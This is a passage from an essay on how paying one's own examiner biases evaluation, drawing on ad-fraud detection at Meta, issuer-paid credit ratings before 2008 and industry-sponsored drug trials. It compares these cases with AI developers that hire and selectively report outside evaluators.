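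If the two advertisers value the ad about equally, the winner limits its budget too, and the search engine earns less than it would without fraud. Wilbur and Zhu conclude that a search engine might fight fake clicks hardest where bidding is close, and do less where one advertiser dominates, as in searches for a brand name. They offer no evidence that any search engine behaves this way. This would be difficult to check, because a search engine that explained its detection methods would help cheats avoid them.

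They thought competition between search engines wouldn't solve this, because advertisers want to reach the users of all of them. They suggested a neutral auditor that could keep the methods secret, and gave Nielsen, which measures television audiences, as an example. By November 2026, Nielsen had agreed to buy DoubleVerify, which still charges by the number of ads it measures.

### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

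Fake traffic mainly costs advertisers money, whereas in a scam ad the advertiser cheats users, who took no part in the sale of the ad. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (the article is included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

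According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more. It could therefore keep selling ads to an advertiser that it thought was 90 percent likely to be a fraud. It charged suspected scammers more to win ad auctions, which discouraged them but also brought in more money from the scam ads that still ran. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk.

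Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view." He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15 percent was not a hard limit, and that the higher charges had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. User reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months, he said.

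Meta did look for the fault, and measured it in detail. It behaved like the developer in the earlier example who faced an expensive repair. A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, suggests that Meta could repair the fault. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered it shut down.

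### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

An advertiser loses a fraction of a cent to fraud at a time. Over millions of impressions, it can estimate its average loss, lower its bids and keep buying ads. It can also stop buying ads, as Uber did, to see what changes. Neither method would reveal the most serious faults in an AI model. A model might help a criminal break into a power company only once in several years of otherwise good service, so a customer could not estimate an average loss and would notice nothing unusual in its monthly figures.

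Advertisers tolerate fake clicks partly because they can afford them. AI customers could be more careful, because a single large failure could ruin a company or the career of the person who chose the model. But when such failures are rare, that person has a good chance of changing jobs before one happens.

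## Choosing one's own examiner: what credit ratings show

Bond investors also face losses that are rare and large. A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government, the issuer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for an issuer that has defaulted, and BBB or better counts as "investment grade." Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even 20 years before repayment is due, so investors may not learn for a long time that a rating was too generous.

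Since the early 1970s, issuers have usually paid for their own credit ratings, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and investors have used the ratings for free. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator and publishes the result is in much the same position. Unlike with AI evaluations, however, researchers can check old credit ratings against decades of defaults.

### How an agency rates a pool of mortgages

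An analyst rating an ordinary company can start from its published accounts. Rating a mortgage-backed security requires more guesswork. A bank gathers thousands of home loans into a pool and sells investors claims on the repayments, often in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses. If a $100 million pool has an $80 million AAA tranche at the top, its holders lose nothing until the pool's losses pass $20 million. The rating agency estimates how likely such losses are, and therefore how big the AAA tranche can be.

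The answer depends heavily on whether the borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a pool contains just two loans, and the top tranche gets its money as long as one borrower repays. If each loan has a probability p of default, the probability that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated loans to 1 for loans that always default together. If p is 10 percent and ρ is 0, the top tranche has a 1 percent chance of a loss. If ρ is 0.3, the chance is 3.7 percent, and if ρ is 1 it is 10 percent, which makes the top tranche no safer than a single loan. An analyst who wants a large AAA tranche only has to assume a low ρ. Many of these securities were new, so there was little history to contradict the assumption.

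Banks then built new pools, a kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), out of the tranches of old ones. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that securities backed by mortgages and home equity loans made up 70 percent of the assets in these CDOs on average, and that about three-quarters of the mortgages came from just two years, 2005 and 2006. When the housing market collapsed, the mortgages failed together. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of pooled securities, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. CDOs of this kind accounted for $218 billion, or 42 percent, of the losses that financial institutions worldwide had announced.

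### When the issuer began to pay

The agencies originally charged investors for their ratings. By 1970, cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying, which may be why the agencies began charging issuers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974.

S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings four years after Moody's did, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses that gap as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only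 for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and finds that issuer-paid ratings were more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. The proposed explanation is that an issuer with a contract tells the agency more about its business. Both findings could be true, because a paying client may give the examiner better information and also put some pressure on it to be lenient.

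A more recent comparison is less favorable to issuer-pays. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that charges subscribers. Moody's ratings changed less often, which some investors like, but they were slower to reflect default risk and ranked borrowers by risk less accurately. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but its ratings still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for that.

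Charging investors creates a different conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This would suit investors who want the extra interest but are allowed to hold only well-rated bonds.

### Inflated ratings from honest raters

An issuer can also get an inflated rating without pressuring anyone, through rating shopping, which means asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favorable. This was easy with pooled securities before the crisis, because an agency typically got its fee only if the issuer used its rating. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, add that the banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they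 asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

Suppose a security has a 6 percent chance of default. Each agency makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8 percent, so its estimates are right on average. The issuer publishes the lowest estimate it gets. The agencies might disagree less about a simpler security, with each estimating 5.5, 6 or 6.5 percent.

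| Estimates the issuer collects | Average published risk, complex security | Average published risk, simple security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

With three agencies to choose from, the published risk of the complex security is more than a fifth too low on average, even though none of the agencies is biased. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed this argument in 2009 and used it in an article for CEPR to explain why a payment system from the 1970s caused so much trouble only decades later. When a security is simple, the agencies' estimates are nearly identical, and the issuer earns more by publishing them all because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Above a certain level of complexity, the issuer earns more by hiding the worse estimates. An issuer may even prefer a more complicated security because the agencies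 will disagree about it more.

Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they usually didn't. Brian Clarkson, then Moody's president, acknowledged that ratings shopping was common and that the market couldn't tell which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired. A reader of an AI developer's system card has the same problem if the developer can leave out an evaluator's results.

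### When reputation stops protecting the rating

The agencies' usual defense is that they live off their reputation. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled when this is true. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets a signal that is correct with probability e. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency earns a fee F only if the issuer accepts the rating, and loses R in future business if an investment that it rated highly defaults. After a bad signal, the agency's expected loss from giving a good rating anyway is epR. It therefore has a reason to inflate the rating when

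F > epR.

For example, suppose the fee is $300,000, the signal is right 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 25 percent chance of default and a scandal would cost the agency $2 million. Inflating the rating would cost $400,000 on average, which is more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. Fewer bad investments default in a boom. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected cost drops to $160,000 and the agency gains by inflating. Booms also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises the fee an agency can charge. By the same reasoning, reputation will probably be a weak restraint on AI evaluators when the faults they overlook rarely cause visible harm.

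An agency also has more reason to please a large client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined one sample of deals backed by risky mortgages and found that 12 banks had arranged 80 percent of them. For CDOs, 11 banks had arranged 92 percent.

In the basic version of Bolton and colleagues' model, two rating agencies often serve the market worse than one. Investors have more opinions to compare, but the issuer can shop between the agencies. When the agencies' future profits determine the value of their reputation, a single agency is always better.

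Becker and Milbourn tested how competition between rating agencies affected corporate bond ratings. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare what happened to its rivals' ratings. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted default less well. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

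Shopping can't easily explain this result, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that already differed from the rest. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, whose predictions investors can check much sooner than credit ratings and whom investors pay indirectly.

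Car inspections are a second case, with far more examiners. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analyzes 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass and stations want drivers to come back, while the extra pollution mostly harms other people. Because the state restricted prices, stations had few other ways to compete, and some competed by being lenient.

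### What one agency added to its own model

Griffin and Tang obtained the data that one of the three major agencies used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They built their own simple simulation and found that it mostly agreed with the agency's model, so the model was fairly standard. They then compared the share of each CDO that the model would have rated AAA with the share that actually got that rating.

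The agency often departed from its model, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. On average, they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 percent, but the agency allowed 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the model supported about 85 percent and the agency added almost nothing. The bank's choice of manager, insurance and other protections didn't explain the difference. CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later.

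The agency also relaxed its AAA standard. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its published limit on the chance of default, and most of the rest met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

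These adjustments were matters of judgment, so an analyst could approve one without thinking it was dishonest. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An agency may not have needed a threat from the bank, because it could see what its rival was willing to do.

### Why the buyers didn't object

Many investors wanted high ratings too, even though they were the ones who lost money when a bad security defaulted. Governments had written ratings into financial rules, so banks and insurers could hold less capital, the money that absorbs losses, against highly rated securities. Many pension funds could buy only investment-grade bonds. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, CDO tranches also paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating.

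A pension fund manager may have to buy safe bonds while their boss compares the fund's returns with those of its rivals. A risky tranche rated AAA satisfies the rules and pays extra. An accurate rating of BBB would protect the pensioners but make the tranche less useful to the manager. The manager is like the marketing employee who bought fake clicks, except that here government rules made the inflated rating valuable.

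In the model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013), a rating agency stops investigating and just sells good ratings if the rules give highly rated securities a large enough advantage, because buyers will pay for the regulatory benefit alone. The economist Charles Calomiris has also argued that regulated investors wanted inflated ratings because these let them take more risk than the rules intended. But Benmelech and Dlugosz note that money market funds could hold securities in any of the top three rating categories, so the rule for those funds doesn't explain the demand for AAA in particular. Many investors may have treated AAA as meaning "no risk."

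In 2007, Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the company's board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). He explained that issuers wanted high ratings, investors didn't want downgrades and bankers tried to game the agencies. This is close to a situation in which nobody able to look for faults wants to find them. The issuer, the agency and many of the buyers gained from a favorable rating, and regulators relied on the ratings. Much of the damage fell on others, including pensioners and the taxpayers who later rescued banks.

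Inflated ratings can persist even when some investors recognize them. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises if an agency downgrades the borrower. Banks charged more for these loans when the agency had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade, which suggests that they recognized the conflict. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them faster. The buyers, often less informed investment funds, didn't demand the same compensation, so a bank that understood the problem could protect itself by selling them the loan.

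### Bad incentives or bad models?

Ratings of corporate bonds were far more reliable, although issuers paid for those too. Treasury & Risk (2011) reported on a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings, in which 1.8 percent of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2 percent of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The issuer-pays model alone can't explain such a large gap.

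Some of the difference must have come from mistakes. The agencies had little experience with the new mortgages and underestimated how many would default at once. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that complexity alone should make some ratings too high and others too low. For mistakes to make ratings too high overall, many raters had to make the same one, and they may well have all underestimated the correlation between defaults. Benmelech and Dlugosz consider the agencies' reliance on models that ignored this correlation one of the main causes of the collapse. More than 80 percent of the tranches they studied had ratings from two or three agencies, which gave issuers less opportunity to shop for ratings.

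The evidence on rating shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favorable opinions. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. That fits better with agencies matching each other's leniency than with issuers picking an agency that had erred in their favor.

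Honest error also can't explain why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study nearly always favored the client when it departed from its own model. According to a research summary in Review of Finance, agencies were most optimistic about the kinds of bonds that earned them the most. In 2005, they earned 2.5 times as much from structured securities, such as CDOs, as from corporate bonds. Corporate bonds also gave them less room for optimism, because anyone could read the issuer's accounts, and Moody's and S&P would publish a rating whether or not the issuer hired them. Bad incentives can also keep a bad model in use, since an agency has little reason to replace a model whose mistakes are profitable.

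Defenders of issuer-pays note that the ratings were still informative. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. It concludes that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. But an agency can rank securities in the right order and still rate all of them too high, which matters when a rule lets a pension fund buy anything above a fixed grade. An AI evaluation could likewise rank two models correctly by safety and still be wrong about whether either is safe enough to release.

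### Reform after the crisis

In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement under which issuers would pay the three agencies upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still collect several ratings and publish the best. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require every rating an issuer requests to be published. They warn that an agency paid upfront might work less carefully, so a regulator might also have to check its methods.

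Congress considered a more radical change in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote much of US financial regulation. An amendment that passed the Senate would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still have paid but no longer chosen the agency that gave the first rating. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea and let it decide whether a rule was necessary. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system. Opponents had argued that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Some proposals for AI evaluation have since revived the idea of assignment.

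Other reforms had uneven results. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues that new rules for the agencies between 2006 and 2010 failed to improve ratings, and that one of them made ratings shopping worse. Regulators also reduced the role of ratings in capital rules for banks and insurers, which may have done more good because it gave buyers less reason to want an inflated rating.

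The government also sued. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's nearly $864 million in 2017 to settle claims over their ratings before the crisis, and both promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether such pressure worked by studying loans whose interest depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line that charged the same interest whether S&P rated the company A+ or A, but a downgrade from A to A− would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. If agencies ignore what a downgrade costs their clients, they should be no less likely to downgrade a company when its interest would rise.

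A typical increase in the cost of a downgrade (one standard deviation) made a downgrade 26 percent less likely in any given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared when commodity prices crashed and the affected companies could hardly hide their troubles, so the agencies weren't simply missing information. The agencies' behavior stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements had changed it.

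Regulators have continued to find conflicts of interest. In 2021, the European Securities and Markets Authority fined Moody's €3.7 million over conflicts involving its shareholders. A year later, S&P agreed to pay $20 million in a case about a mortgage security it had rated in 2017. According to the SEC, S&P had given the issuer favorable early feedback because of a calculation error. When its analysts found the error, its sales staff pressed them to deliver the favorable rating anyway.

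## Bias without fraud: what company-sponsored clinical trials show

Rating agencies could raise a rating through informal adjustments that outsiders never saw. Drug companies have less freedom because clinical trials follow strict rules. Researchers randomly assign patients to get either the new drug or a comparator, which is an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got which. Yet a company's drug tends to do better in trials that the company pays for, even when those trials follow all of these rules.

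### How a well-run trial can favor its sponsor

The sponsor pays for the trial and often designs it. It can influence the outcome in several ways, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions, according to researchers who reviewed the evidence (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak treatment, or with a good one at too low a dose. It can choose an endpoint (the measure of whether the drug worked) that suits its product. It can end the trial before slow side effects appear. If the result is still bad, it can leave the trial unpublished.

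Suppose a new antidepressant and an old one each help 50 percent of patients at their usual doses, but the old one helps only 40 percent at a low dose. A company runs a trial that gives each drug to 400 patients. If it uses the usual dose of the old drug, the new one has about a 2.5 percent chance of beating it by a statistically significant margin, meaning one that luck alone would rarely produce. If it uses the low dose, the chance is about 81 percent. The company can report every number truthfully, including the dose, and only a reader who knows the old drug well will notice that the dose was too low.

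Researchers often disagree about what counts as a fair test. In a 1996 review without industry funding, researchers concluded that St. John's wort, an herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's investigators criticized the earlier research for using inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that the Pfizer trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's advocates didn't expect it to help.

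The wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the threshold for a dangerous score can all affect the result of an AI test, as dose and comparator can in a drug trial. A model may fail at a hacking task only because the tester gave it no way to run code. If a model gives dangerous help in 2 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once has a 2 percent chance of seeing the problem, while one who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance. The developer could honestly report either test, and unless it registered its method in advance, readers wouldn't know whether it had tried others first.

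### What reviews of thousands of trials found

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored research with other research. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The resulting review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), found that sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The review had too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship affected the reporting of side effects.

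The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard quality checks, such as whether patients were randomly assigned to treatments, and better on blinding. A reviewer who relied on those checks would have missed the bias.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in newer research. The results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Companies also control much of the work. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of them. This left few outsiders able to check whether anyone had altered the data, though it doesn't show that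 anyone did.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Companies may pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, in which case sponsored drugs would do better even if every trial were fair. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this possibility by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors.

Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a drug from its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so Wyeth's skill at picking good drugs can't explain the difference.

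Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show how the method works. When paroxetine's maker was involved, 47 percent of patients improved on the drug and 31 percent on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of 2 points. Oostrom therefore estimates the sponsorship effect for this pair at 14 points. Subtracting the placebo result removes differences between trials that affect both groups, such as how many patients would have recovered anyway.

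Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved. Companies did fund better drugs and choose weaker comparators, but those choices can't explain a difference between trials of the same two drugs. Sponsored trials also tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when its results might have been unusually good by luck. When Oostrom used only trials published after the drug's approval, the effect of sponsorship shrank by about 15 percent. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressants, and the result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

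The effect was 39 percent in drug pairs for which at least one trial had no company sponsor, but 83 percent when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials. Rival companies sponsored some of those trials and wanted the opposite result. Drug companies therefore have competitors with the money and motive to find weaknesses in their products. Such competitors were scarce in the credit rating business. However, a competitor's trial is likely to be biased too.

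Oostrom found no sign that sponsors chose doses, patients or trial lengths that helped their own drugs. Those choices explained only about 4 percent of the effect, although the estimate is imprecise and the data left out some details, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. The low-dose trick in the example above may therefore matter less in psychiatry than not publishing bad results.

To estimate how much non-publication mattered, Oostrom looked up antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23 percent had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one included. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that had come to light, non-publication would explain between 50 and 90 percent of the sponsorship effect. This estimate is rough because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

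### The trials that doctors didn't see

Researchers can find some unpublished trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his coauthors, compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with the articles in medical journals. The trials involved 12,564 patients and covered 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved.

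The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, and nearly all of those were published in journals. Only 11 percent of the rest were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment. The others were either unpublished or published in articles that made them look positive. As a result, the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's files, which made the benefit look about a third larger in the journals. For individual drugs, the FDA's figure was between 10 and 41 percent lower than the published one, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

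In Oostrom's data, a drug's poor performance made publication much less likely when its maker was involved, but only slightly less likely otherwise. Researchers could evidently publish disappointing results, so any preference journals have for exciting ones can't be the whole explanation.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had run 30 trials of these drugs with 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged 15 of them successful. All 15 appeared in journals as successes. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) appeared as failures, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The published results still exaggerated the average benefit, but by 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and they found no reporting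 bias for the two newest drugs.

Six of the failed trials were never published. The other two, both of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, show how a failed trial can be reported as a success without false data. An article combined the two trials and changed the method of accounting for patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant and appeared in the article's summary, while the separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the original method, the result was not significant.

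### What changed when researchers had to register trials

Registration means listing a trial publicly and naming its main endpoint in advance. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post their results. Without registration, a researcher can measure many things and report whichever looks best. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better on each measure, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so on at least one of ten unrelated measures.

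*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 from 2000 on. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so the success rate might have stayed about the same if researchers had been free to choose their endpoint after seeing the results.

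Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an effective treatment instead of a placebo. Unpublished failures probably weren't the cause either, because researchers published nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the change. Their results also suggest that publicly funded researchers are tempted to pick an endpoint that makes the treatment look good, since an interesting success can help a career.

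Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank significantly after 2005. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for this was weaker. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, so registration may explain only part of the decline.

Outright manipulation seems to be less of a problem. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, studied the main results that companies and researchers had reported to the US registry. They found no suspicious cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance, which would have appeared if researchers had often adjusted their analyses until they just passed it.

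### A regulator that can refuse

Credit rating and online advertising have no equivalent of the FDA, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The FDA receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so a company can't hide a failed trial or a switched endpoint from the agency. The company also has to report the results of every mid-stage and late-stage trial. FDA reviewers can check the company's analysis against individual patient records, and they can refuse approval if the evidence doesn't persuade them. Bond investors often didn't know which rating agencies an issuer had consulted, but the FDA knew about all 74 antidepressant trials.

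Doctors can miss trial results that the FDA has seen. The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in 2011 after two successful trials and five failed ones. Both successful trials appeared in journals, but Turner and colleagues found no article on any of the failed ones. The FDA's published review described them, but few doctors are likely to read it before prescribing the drug.

### When the industry helps pay the regulator

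Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees toward the cost of reviewing their applications. In 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline, which by 2008 was six months for the most important new drugs and ten months for the others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

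This differs from issuer-pays because a company that expects a refusal can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, and the FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. The fees mainly give the agency a reason to hurry. If it misses too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars and the failure will be public immediately, while the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug may take years to appear.

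In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published evidence that the FDA made worse decisions when it hurried to meet a deadline. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 percent later received the most serious kind of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

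*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis and found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. The most important drugs, if still under review, were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a serious new warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have neglected the final steps of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

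The finding is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added other possible causes to the analysis, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant." Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's reputation was at stake. But the objection is reasonable, because reviewers may take longest over the drugs they doubt most, and those drugs could cause more trouble whatever the deadline. Even if the link is real, earlier access to good drugs may have helped more patients than the deadlines harmed.

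### Duties that the FDA seldom enforces

The FDA has less power over a company once its drug is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the FDA often lets companies finish safety or effectiveness studies after approval, and that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes more encouraging research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that needed them, and had published most of the results. Both findings could be true if companies usually finish the studies but are often late.

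The duty to post trial results has been harder to enforce. Companies and researchers generally have to post results within a year after a trial's main data collection ends, and the FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day if they miss the deadline, according to Citeline (2026). By 2022, the FDA could have charged more than $5 billion in fines, but it hadn't collected them. In March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials, according to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The FDA's analysis had found no posted results for nearly 30 percent of the trials that were very probably required to post them.

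The FDA had sent only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, published after the reminders went out. This is possibly because the agency has little to gain from enforcement. It already receives the results it needs to judge a new drug, while the doctors and patients who would benefit from the missing results may not know the trial took place. The agency later sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

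## How AI evaluators depend on the companies they test

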